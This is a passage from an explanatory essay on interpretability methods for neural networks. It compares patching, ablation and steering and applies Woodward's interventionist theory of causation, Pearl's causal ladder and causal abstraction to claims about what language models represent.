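Patching measures how much the activity of one part of a network differs between two inputs, while ablation measures the level of that activity on one of them. Either measurement can be large when the other is small.

Suppose that two parts each contribute −0.5 on $x_B$ and +1 on $x_A$, and nothing else affects the score. The score on $x_B$ is −1, so each part supplies half the margin. Ablating either part leaves −0.5, and the answer is still B. Patching either part from $x_A$ gives $1-0.5=0.5$, and the answer changes to A. A researcher who used only patching would conclude that each part controls the decision, while one who used only ablation would conclude that neither part is needed.

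Ablation can also have an effect when patching has none. Suppose one part contributes −3 to the score on both inputs, while another contributes 2 on $x_B$ and 4 on $x_A$. Ablating the first part on $x_B$ changes the score from −1 to 2 and flips the answer. Patching it changes nothing because its value is the same on both inputs. The network needs this part to get $x_B$ right, even though the part carries no information about which input the network received.

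Khemais ablates by editing weights, while most researchers edit activations. Khemais also proves that the two methods give identical results when only one part is involved, so this difference doesn't explain the disagreement.

Khemais tested whether trained networks behave like this, using small transformers that look up values in a list to answer questions in two formats. In one network, patching a single layer component flipped the answer 85% of the time, but with that component ablated, the network still answered 57% of the questions in the affected format correctly. The two methods gave different results, though ablation clearly did harm too.

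In a second network, ablating one attention head caused a specific wrong answer to 93% of questions in the first format, while the network still got 96% right in the second. Ablating the same head together with another component in its layer reversed the pattern, with 99.7% right in the first format and a specific wrong answer to 97.7% in the second. The larger ablation removed both the information about format and a constant push towards one answer. This push was larger than the margin by which that answer would otherwise have won (6.3 against 4.2). Someone who ran only one of these ablations could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which format the head served.

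Real layers aren't purely additive either, because removing a head changes the input to everything after it. Across 39 ablations, the larger this interaction was, the less often the additive model predicted the network's answer (a rank correlation of −0.83). The clean cutoff for failure that Khemais first inferred from 14 of these ablations did not hold for the other 25. It is best to run both tests on each part and to try several subsets when removing more than one.

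### Dormant pathways

Patching a single direction has a further problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate with a network of three hidden units. On input $x$ the hidden activation is $h=(x,0,x)$, and the output is

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The readout doesn't use $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero, although it would affect the output if it weren't. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ disconnected and $h_2$ dormant.

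Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 replaces $h$ with $h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v$, where $h'$ is the activation on another input. Let $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one, and patch from $x'=5$ into $x=1$. The activation changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, as it would if the patch had found where the network stores $x$. But the output changed because the variation in $h_1$ pushed $h_2$ to a value it never normally has.

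A transformer's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each word's position separately, have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 output dimensions, so its output weights ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden space. DAS selects a direction only by its effect on the model's output, so nothing prevents it from choosing one that combines disconnected and dormant parts. A more flexible map than a rotation could find such a combination in even more ways.

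In the published version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report this happening in the task with Mary and John. They patched between sentences that list the names in opposite orders, aiming to make GPT-2 small give the repeated name instead of the correct one. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit gap between the names. At 100%, the model no longer preferred the correct name.

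| What they patched at layer 8 | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later weights use | 14% | 128% |

The residual-stream direction passes the test because it works about as well without its unused part. Removing the unused part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP activation doesn't help at all, which suggests that the model doesn't normally send the order of the names through this layer.

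In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". (Geiger is also an author of the published paper.) They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good description of what a network represents may well include such directions. They also show that $h_3$, the direction everyone agrees is faithful, can fail the test. The readout uses only the part $(0,0.4,0.2)$ of $h_3$, and by their calculation, patching this part from $x'=5$ into $x=1$ gives 1.8 instead of 5.

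The patching formula requires rescaling the part to length 1, which that calculation doesn't do. With rescaling, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes the test. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because the readout of a network with a single output uses only one direction. So we can't use the toy network to check whether the test works.

The reply's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own work on a larger model, they commonly got accuracies of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the gap by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

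Both sides accept that the direction can affect the output. The whole-MLP patch is probably the most useful comparison for testing whether the unmodified model relies on it, because that patch doesn't depend on splitting the direction into used and unused parts. The toy network shows the same pattern, since patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely gives the activation $(5,0,1)$ and leaves the output at 1.

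The MLP result can also be read another way, since Makelov and colleagues note that a dormant pathway is mathematically equivalent to two active pathways that always cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example with the output $h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every natural input. Patching only $h_2$ from $(3,3,-1,-1)$ into $(1,1,1,1)$ changes the output from 1 to −1, the correct output for the source input. The patch does this by breaking the cancellation between $h_1$ and $h_2$, while the network normally relies on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Makelov and colleagues concede that whether a direction in their toy network counts as illusory depends on the choice of axes, since a rotation can make the illusory direction look faithful. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, and they think it unlikely that nearly every MLP layer contains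 hidden pathways that cancel this precisely.

### What should replace the missing part?

The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. Suppose a unit has the value 5 on the 90% of inputs where the correct answer is "no" and 15 on the 10% where it is "yes". The network outputs "yes" if the value is above 5.5, "no" if it is between 4 and 5.5, and nonsense if it is below 4, which never occurs naturally.

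| Replacement | Value | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% |
| Mean | 6 | 90% |
| Resampled (the value from a random input) | 5 or 15 | 18% |
| Optimal constant | 5 | 10% |

Zero and mean ablation make this unit look vital, while optimal ablation suggests that removing it does little harm. Optimal ablation, which Ahmad and colleagues mention as a response to this sensitivity to the replacement value, uses the constant that keeps the network's average loss lowest, so any other constant would do at least as much damage. Even the mean can be a value the unit doesn't naturally take, as it is here. Resampling always uses a value the unit naturally takes, but can still combine it with other activations that would never occur alongside it.

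The same replacement can also be a different intervention on each input. Using Ahmad and colleagues' scale, let $m$ be the average of a neuron's values on two matched statements, and let $\Delta$ be its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. Replacing the neuron's value with $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

If the neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, well past full reversal at −1. If the values are 2.1 and 1.9, the dose is −20. If the mean over the whole dataset is 2.2, mean ablation gives the first pair a dose of 0.2, which is close to neutral at 0, but gives the second pair a dose of 2, which doubles the signal the researcher wanted to remove.

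The apparent amount of self-repair depends on the dose because a counterweight's contribution does. A counterweight with a slope of −1 and a baseline of 0 contributes −1 in the intact model, −0.2 at a dose of 0.2, and +1 at full reversal. The measured repair would therefore be 0.8 in one experiment and 2 in another. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this by setting the dose separately for each pair. That requires a matched counterpart for every input, which is easy to write for a true-or-false statement but much harder for open-ended text. Without one, a researcher can at least repeat the ablation with several replacement values and see whether the conclusion changes.

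### When several interventions agree

Agreement between interventions is most useful when they would fail for different reasons. Gong and colleagues compared several ways of choosing eight backup heads in GPT-2 and tested each choice with three interventions. First, they removed the main heads, froze the chosen ones, and measured the further loss in the logit gap. Second, they added the chosen heads to a partial circuit and measured how far its response to losing the main heads still differed from the full model's. Third, they ablated the chosen heads along with the main ones and compared the output with that from ablating the known backups instead.

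| How the heads were chosen | Loss when frozen | Remaining difference in response | KL divergence from ablating known backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effect after the main heads are removed | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Size of effect after the main heads are removed | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| At random | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Choosing heads by the size of their effect gave the best result on the partial-circuit test. But freezing those heads did almost nothing, and ablating them reproduced the effect of ablating the known backups about as poorly as ablating random heads did. The heads chosen by growth did well on all three tests, but their advantage was small when Gong and colleagues compared the logit gaps after ablation instead of the whole output. By that measure, the growth-chosen heads were 0.99 away from the known backups, and random heads were 1.24 away.

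All three tests remove the same three main heads, so an unnatural state created by that removal could affect every result. Scoring one ablation with several metrics has the same weakness. More evidence comes from combining patching with ablation, using several replacement values, and patching both the whole component and a direction inside it.

Disagreement between these tests is often informative. If patching a component changes the answer but ablating it doesn't, other components may supply enough of the margin to preserve the answer. If only ablation changes the answer, the component may supply something that both inputs need. If patching a direction changes the answer but patching the whole component doesn't, the direction patch may have activated a dormant pathway or broken a cancellation.

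Even if all tests agree, they cover only the contexts the researcher tried. In Grant and colleagues' three-answer network, every test with the outside number below 0.75 would support the same conclusion. The network would give the unexpected answer C only when that number was above 0.75.

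## What does the interventionist theory of causation require?

Patching a component can change a network's answer when ablating it does not, and both results can be accurate. Their causal interpretation depends on what counts as a cause. The philosopher James Woodward set out the interventionist theory of causation in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. On this theory, X causes Y if some suitable manipulation of X would change Y. Most of the theory's detail concerns which manipulations are suitable.

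### Setting a value and observing it

Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so a low reading predicts a storm. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$ for setting X to the value x, as opposed to observing that X has that value. In his notation,

$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{low reading})>P(\text{storm}),\qquad P(\text{storm}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{low reading}))=P(\text{storm})$$

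A probe can predict a network's output from an activation that doesn't affect that output, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it. This can happen when an earlier layer affects both the activation and the output.

Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, gives two examples of why deliberately changing X and seeing Y change isn't enough to show that X causes Y. An experimenter who pushes a barometer's needle down whenever the air pressure is low will find that storms follow. And patients who take a useless drug may recover because of the placebo effect.

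In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) states a minimal condition for causation. X causes Y in circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changes the value of X would also change the value of Y.

An intervention has to change X, so setting a unit to zero tests nothing if the unit is already at zero. This limits what Hayne and colleagues' ablations of quiet units can show. Woodward's theory allows absences to be causes, as when a plant dies because a gardener didn't water it, so a unit's inactivity can also be a cause.

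### Direct, total and contributing causes

X can affect Y by more than one route. Suppose X affects Y directly and also through Z:

$$Z=bX,\qquad Y=aX+cZ$$

Raising X by 1 changes Y by $a+bc$, which is the total effect. If $a=-bc$, the two routes cancel and no intervention on X alone changes Y. X is still a direct cause of Y, because raising X by 1 changes Y by $a$ when a separate intervention holds Z fixed. X is also a contributing cause along the route through Z, which carries an effect of $bc$.

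Ablating a part measures its total effect, including any compensation by later parts. Gong and colleagues froze GPT-2's backup heads at their normal values, which isolated the portion of that effect that passes through the backups. Compensation therefore doesn't make ablation a faulty intervention, but it makes a small total effect poor evidence that the ablated part has no direct effect.

Geneticists face the same problem when a backup group of genes takes over from a main group that has stopped working. They can switch off the backup with one intervention, then vary the main group with another.

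### Four conditions on an intervention

Woodward and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock set four conditions that rule out cases like the useless drug. In these conditions, I is the intervention on X, and Y is the possible effect.

- M1: I alone determines the value of X, so X's usual causes no longer influence it.
- M2: I doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
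- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The useless drug fails M2 because giving the pill helps patients by a route that doesn't depend on its contents. The weather-watching experimenter fails M3 because air pressure affects both the experimenter's choices and the storms.

The next table applies the conditions to the interventions researchers use on networks. Here X is an activation's component along one direction, and Y is the output.

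| | Ablation | Patching | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Met, because a neutral value replaces the old one | Met, because a value from another input replaces the old one | Not met, because the old value remains and the researcher adds to it |
| M2 | Met | Met | Met |
| M3 | Met if the replacement is the same for every input | Not met if the source input depends on the current one | Not met if the strength depends on the current input |
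| M4 | Met | Met | Met |

Networks satisfy most of these conditions easily because the experimenter can write a value directly into the computation. In Pearl's framework, each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Patching does this almost literally, since the network computes everything before and after the patch with its usual weights.

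Steering fails M1 because the prompt still influences how far the activation extends along the chosen direction. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines call this a soft intervention. Giving people random amounts of extra income is another example, because their other income still varies for its usual reasons. A soft intervention can provide good evidence of causation if the amount added is unrelated to the variable's other causes, and steering every prompt at the same strength meets that requirement.

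M3 can fail when a researcher patches each prompt with a matched opposite. The prompt then determines the patched value and also affects the output by other routes, so comparing outputs across prompts could mislead in the same way as the weather-watcher's experiment. A simple remedy, unavailable in medicine, is to run the network twice on exactly the same prompt, with and without the patch. Any difference must then come from the patch, provided the sampling of tokens uses the same random numbers both times.

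None of the four conditions requires X to take a value it normally has. Woodward even allows interventions that no physical process could carry out. For example, anything massive enough to move the Moon would probably also disturb the tides directly, but we can still use Newton's theory to calculate what the tides would do if only the Moon's pull changed. So an edit that pushes an activation far outside its usual range can establish a true causal claim about the network, though that claim may be useless for explaining how the network handles ordinary inputs.

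### One edit, several changes

In the table, X is a component along a direction, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about properties, such as whether a request is harmful. The conditions are much harder to meet for properties. In an example that goes back to John Locke, pounding an almond changes its colour, texture and taste. If someone then refuses to eat it, the experiment doesn't show that the colour was the reason. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed because it changes other possible causes of Y along with X.

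Several of the edits described earlier are fat-handed. INLP removed an unrelated quantity along with the target property in the two-unit example, and one of Khorasani and colleagues' edits to Llama 3 8B badly disrupted a second grammatical property.

An edit that changes only one direction can therefore still be a fat-handed intervention on a property, because it may change other properties too. If removing a direction that encodes harmfulness stops a model from refusing, the direction affects refusal, but it is still unclear whether harmfulness does, because the direction may also encode other properties.

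Suppose the edit removes information about harmfulness and about whether the request is a question. The researcher can make a second edit that removes only the information about whether the request is a question. If the model still refuses, losing that information can't by itself explain the first result. This check works only for properties that someone has thought to measure.

### Grading causal claims

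The minimal condition is easy to satisfy. In a large network, pushing activations far enough along almost any direction in an early layer probably changes some output. Woodward's further criteria distinguish among causal claims that meet this minimum.

| Claim | What the experiment has to show |
|---|---|
| This direction matters for refusal | At least one intervention on it changes whether the model refuses |
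| This direction reliably controls refusal | The effect holds over a range of strengths and prompts (invariance) |
| It controls refusal and little else | Other behaviour stays nearly the same (specificity) |
| This direction is the right thing to name, not the whole layer or one narrow feature | Refusal varies with this direction, and variation in the details it leaves out makes no difference (proportionality) |

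A causal relationship is invariant over the range of interventions under which it continues to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a spring, whose force stays proportional to its extension until it breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range, though it also fails at extremes. Ahmad and colleagues tested something similar by fitting a line to a neuron's effects at three doses and using it to predict the effects at other doses. A causal relationship should also be stable when background conditions change. The patch in Grant and colleagues' three-answer network fails this test because it gives the expected answer in only some contexts.

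Invariance is different from the number of systems a claim covers. If a neural circuit found in one kind of animal turns out to exist in many others, we learn nothing more about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on. Similarly, finding a matching SAE feature in ten other models wouldn't deepen an explanation of what the feature does in the first.

A cause can be specific in that it has few other effects, or in that its many settings produce many different values of the effect, as with a volume dial but not an on/off switch. Testing whether a cause has few other effects requires measuring the rest of the output, for example with the KL divergence on unrelated prompts.

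In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues measure specificity with information theory and show that it isn't well defined without a probability for each state of the cause. Suppose four settings of a direction produce four different answers. If all four settings are equally likely, knowing the setting gives 2 bits of information about the answer. If one setting has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it gives about 0.24 bits. Two researchers testing the same direction could therefore report very different specificity if they tried its settings in different proportions.

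Proportionality concerns how broadly to describe the cause. Imagine a pigeon that pecks at anything red and nothing else. When it pecks at a scarlet target, "scarlet caused the peck" and "red caused the peck" both meet the minimal condition. But "red" fits better, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. Suppose separate features in a language model for requests about weapons and drugs both lead to refusal through one shared direction. Naming the weapons feature as the cause of refusal is too narrow, and naming the whole layer is too broad because most changes to the layer don't affect refusal.

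A vague description of the cause can also make the intervention ambiguous. "Make the target non-scarlet" could mean crimson or green, with different results for the pigeon. "Remove the unit" has the same problem, because the damage can depend on the replacement value. Stating that value removes much of the ambiguity. Woodward also describes a stricter definition of causation, under which every way of making the change must have the same effect. "Removing this unit breaks the network" can therefore be true under the minimal definition and false under the stricter one. Dong proposes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it.

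### Pearl's ladder

Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs. Association is about whether A and B occur together, intervention is about whether changing A changes B, and counterfactuals are about whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

Two small systems show why observation is not enough. Let X be an early activation, Y a later unit and Z the output, with U and V standing for other influences:

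$$\text{System 1: }Y=X+U,\quad Z=Y+V$$

$$\text{System 2: }Y=X+U,\quad Z=X+W,\quad W=U+V$$

X, Y and Z have the same values in both systems, so we can't tell from their correlations which system is the real one. But an intervention that raises Y by 1 raises Z by 1 in system 1 and doesn't change Z in system 2.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability research and argue that many papers report evidence from one rung in the language of a higher one. Their main example is refusal:

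- **Association.** If an activation predicts refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't justify saying that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention.** If replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't follow that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).
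- **Counterfactual.** If a jailbreak has succeeded, the researcher can look for a change to the activation that would have made the model refuse that prompt. Finding one supports a claim about that run of the network only, unless the researcher also has a causal model that covers other inputs.

Joshi and colleagues place SAEs and automatic feature explanations on the bottom rung, and circuit discovery by ablation on the middle rung.

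| Evidence | Rung | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between two layers | Association | The layers arrange the tested inputs in a similar way |
| Probe accuracy | Association | The property is decodable |
| SAE features matched by when they are active | Association | The features respond to similar inputs |
| Average effect of ablation, patching or steering | Intervention | This edit changes the output on the tested prompts |
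| Comparison of the effects of ablating two matched features | Intervention | The two edits do the same thing on the tested inputs |
| Effect of an edit on one recorded run | Counterfactual | The edit would have changed this output |

Matching features by decoder direction alone is weaker than the other evidence on the bottom rung because it compares only learned weights, not activations.

Evidence from a lower rung can support a higher claim when the assumption connecting them is well supported. For example, Li's cosine rule predicted the effects of ablation well because the directions of two SAE features largely determine what each ablation subtracts. Woodward's theory allows such inferences. In his theory, a causal claim is about what an intervention would do, but evidence that doesn't come from interventions can also confirm it.

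The difference between the top two rungs matters because averages can hide individual effects. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts. If a patch makes it answer those 50 and refuse the other 50, the refusal rate doesn't change, although the patch has reversed every decision.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a claim about a precisely specified edit, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the edit and see what happens. Doctors can't run the equivalent test of a drug, since they can't both give it to a patient and withhold it at once. The pessimism is more reasonable for claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because testing them requires knowing which change to the activation amounts to recognising harm.

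Even strong evidence from interventions may be consistent with several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two accounts of a circuit may predict the same result for every ablation so far and differ only under a patch that nobody has tried.

### The case against relying on probes

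Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use Woodward's theory to argue for intervention over probing. They ask the reader to imagine spelling a word with block letters and throwing them into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might decode the word from the ripples, but that would show only that the letters left recoverable traces, not that the pond represents the word.

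The pond is a good analogy for an activation that nothing takes as input, but later layers do take most of a network's activations as input. A successful probe is therefore a better reason to look for a causal role than ripples would be, and some of the probe directions described earlier did have a causal role.

Millière and Buckner present INLP as close to an ideal intervention, which removes one property and leaves the rest of the representation intact. This is hard to accept because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found in their replication that INLP often did less damage than removing random directions.

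A better example from the same chapter is a 2021 experiment on BERT by Ravfogel and colleagues. They edited the activation for a hidden verb to encode that the word was inside a relative clause, then to encode that it was outside one. They tested whether one edit would increase errors in choosing between singular and plural verbs and the other would reduce them, as linguistic theory predicts. General damage to the activation could explain an increase in errors, but it is unlikely to explain a decrease.

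### Does the theory assume what it defines?

M1 to M4 all refer to causes, so the theory can't define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but denies that it makes the theory empty. To test whether X causes Y, one needs to know how the intervention affects X and whether it could affect Y other than through X. One doesn't need to know in advance whether X causes Y; if one did, nobody could learn about causes from experiments.

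This reply works well for a network's units, because the code shows which later values depend on an edited activation. It works less well for properties. To make sure that editing harmfulness doesn't affect refusal by another route, a researcher has to know which other properties refusal depends on, and the experiment may have been meant to discover this.

### Parts and wholes

The theory also has trouble with the relation between a mechanism and its parts. Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and vice versa. But most philosophers of mechanism don't think that parts and wholes cause each other. For example, the movement of a car engine's pistons is part of what the engine is doing.

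*Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* argues that Craver's test, Woodward's theory and this view of parts and wholes only appear to conflict. It explains the experiments as fat-handed interventions, in which one manipulation changes both the whole and the part. In a 2016 paper, Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter also used fat-handedness to analyse the problem, arguing that one can't intervene on a whole without also intervening on some of its parts.

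Directions and units raise the same issue. Suppose a network's output is $y=h_1+h_2$, and let $u=h_1+h_2$ be the value along a direction. If M4 required holding both units fixed while changing $u$, no intervention on $u$ would be possible, so $u$ would count as having no effect on the output. Philosophers call this an exclusion argument and usually discuss it in connection with minds and brains. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes the lower-level states that make it up, and shouldn't have to hold them fixed.

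Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) continue the debate in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, where they develop what they consider the strongest version of the exclusion argument and then propose a way around it. Woodward's reply still seems right for a direction, because $u$ is just a combination of the two units. A researcher can truthfully say that both $u$ and the units affect the output, but shouldn't add the two effects together as if they had separate sources.

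### Which variables?

The output can also be written in terms of $u$ and $v=h_1-h_2$, which together contain the same information as the two units. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are direct causes of the output when the variables are the units, but only $u$ is when the variables are $u$ and $v$. Changing one variable while holding the other fixed also means something different in each case. Raising $h_1$ by 1 with $h_2$ fixed raises both $u$ and $v$ by 1, while raising $u$ by 1 with $v$ fixed raises each unit by 0.5.

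Both descriptions predict the same output for any given change to the activation, so they don't contradict each other, but they differ on how many causes the output has. A similar choice of axes affected whether a direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network counted as illusory.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that interventionism doesn't restrict the choice of variables enough, so it can favour explanations that are either far too detailed or so abstract that they are almost empty. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that interventionism correctly favours moderately abstract explanations, because these best identify which interventions would have changed the outcome.

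Woodward replies to the worry about detail that an explanation has to show what the outcome depends on, and that being able to derive the outcome in principle isn't enough. Richard Feynman had helped create the theory that describes electrons, but in the 1950s he said he didn't understand superconductivity, because nobody had yet shown how it followed from that theory. Similarly, a language model's weights and code determine the result of every possible edit, but a list of billions of weights doesn't show what makes the model refuse.

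Woodward's positive criterion is conditional irrelevance. A higher-level variable is a good choice if, once its value is fixed, the remaining detail makes no difference to the outcome. In the example, the output is 5 whenever $u=5$, whether the units' values are 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. A researcher can test this in a real network by holding an activation fixed along a proposed direction and varying its other components. If refusal changes, the direction leaves out something that refusal depends on.

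## Can causal evidence alone say what a network represents?

Suppose a researcher finds that refusal depends on one direction in a layer, and that the rest of the activation makes no difference. By Woodward's criterion, the direction is a good choice of variable. But the criterion doesn't settle what the direction represents, which could be harmfulness or just the presence of words common in harmful requests. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, the external condition it represents. Interventions can show that a vehicle affects the network's behavior, but it is less clear how far they can establish its content.

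### Three criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property in a given task:

- **Information.** The pattern bears information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can be wrong about the property.

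Grammatical number in BERT seems to meet all three criteria, with a different result bearing on each. Probes could decode it, erasing it made BERT worse at choosing verbs, and reversing it made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time.

| Method | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, or similarity to a known pattern | Tests it | Doesn't test it | Can find wrong values, but can't show that they affect the output |
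| Ablation | Doesn't test it | Tests whether the output depends on the part | Doesn't test it |
| Patching in the opposite value | Relies on other evidence that the patch changes this property | Tests it | Tests it, if the output goes wrong in the predicted way |

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle show in *Representation with a capital 'R'* that evidence about what information a layer contains can leave open how the network uses it. They used two kinds of regression to predict the average response of a face-selective area in one person's brain from one layer of AlexNet. Both predicted responses to new images about equally well. For each regression, they then silenced the 1% of that layer's units with the largest weights and recorded which of 1,000 image categories AlexNet became worse at recognising. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. For one regression, the worst-affected categories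 included trombone and balance beam, whose photographs contained faces; for the other, they included container ship and pole.

Not everyone accepts the third criterion. Harding includes it on the grounds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representation needn't require the possibility of error. Error still has to be explained, however. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true, which makes error impossible.

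The third criterion is useful in experiments, whatever the right definition of representation is. A misrepresentation should lead to the specific answer that would be right if the property were different, while general damage to an activation can cause all kinds of errors.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this idea from one property to a whole hypothesis about how a network solves a task. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and checks whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does.

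Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from research on animal and infant cognition. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the same relation holds in both pairs. Two diamonds followed by two smiling faces should get a "yes", because the objects match within each pair. A diamond and a square followed by a smiling face and a frowning one should also get a "yes", because both pairs differ. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

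1. Set $B_1$ to whether the first two objects are the same.
2. Set $B_2$ to whether the last two are the same.
3. Answer "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

To test the algorithm, one takes a base input and a source input. In the algorithm, one replaces the base value of $B_1$ with the source value and works out the new answer. In the network, one patches the state that supposedly carries $B_1$ and checks whether the output agrees. The general requirement is

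$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ finds the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this equation doesn't say where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own separate set of units.

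Trained networks rarely divide up so neatly. For example, let $b_1$ be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and define $b_2$ in the same way for the second pair. Suppose a network has two hidden units that mix these values:

$$h_1=\frac{b_1+b_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{b_1-b_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \text{output}=\frac{h_1^2-h_2^2}{2}=b_1b_2$$

An output of 1 means "yes" and −1 means "no". In the base input both pairs match, and in the source input neither does. When $B_1$ is set to its source value, the algorithm has one matching pair and one that differs, so it outputs −1.

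| Patch from source to base | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(\sqrt2,\,0)$ | 1 |
| Unit 1 | $(-\sqrt2,\,0)$ | 1 |
| Unit 2 | $(\sqrt2,\,0)$ | 1 |
| Both units | $(-\sqrt2,\,0)$ | 1 |
| Component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,\,-\sqrt2)$ | −1 |

No set of units gives the algorithm's answer when patched. After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate is exactly $b_1$ and the other is $b_2$, and patching the first gives the right result. Geiger and colleagues describe the same pattern in a network trained on this task, where an earlier study found no match between units and variables until the layer was rotated. They therefore define implementation in two stages. An alignment map first rewrites the network's states in new coordinates without losing information, and each variable is then assigned its own coordinates.

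If the match holds, the network's counterpart of $B_2$ seems to represent whether the two faces have the same expression. It carries that information, the output depends on it, and setting it to "different" when both faces smile produces the wrong answer. But this interpretation assumes that the inputs and outputs already represent something. The same circuit could compare arrows instead of faces without any change in its causal structure.

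Errors that arise without an intervention are harder to interpret. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. The natural interpretation is that the network misrepresents those faces, but the network also perfectly matches a second algorithm, in which $B_2$ means "the same, or this particular pair" and is never wrong. Interventions alone therefore favour the account without misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first algorithm might still explain more because it is simpler, or because a larger system treats the odd answer as a mistake and tends to correct it.

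### Any algorithm in any network

A more serious problem is that a match may be too easy to find. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple theories of implementation are trivial, because an ordinary physical object can implement almost any computation if the mapping is loose enough. Many philosophers thought requiring the causal relationships to match would prevent this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it doesn't if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Any network then matches any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

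1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The algorithm fits into the network's layers in the right order, with a unit for each variable and at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

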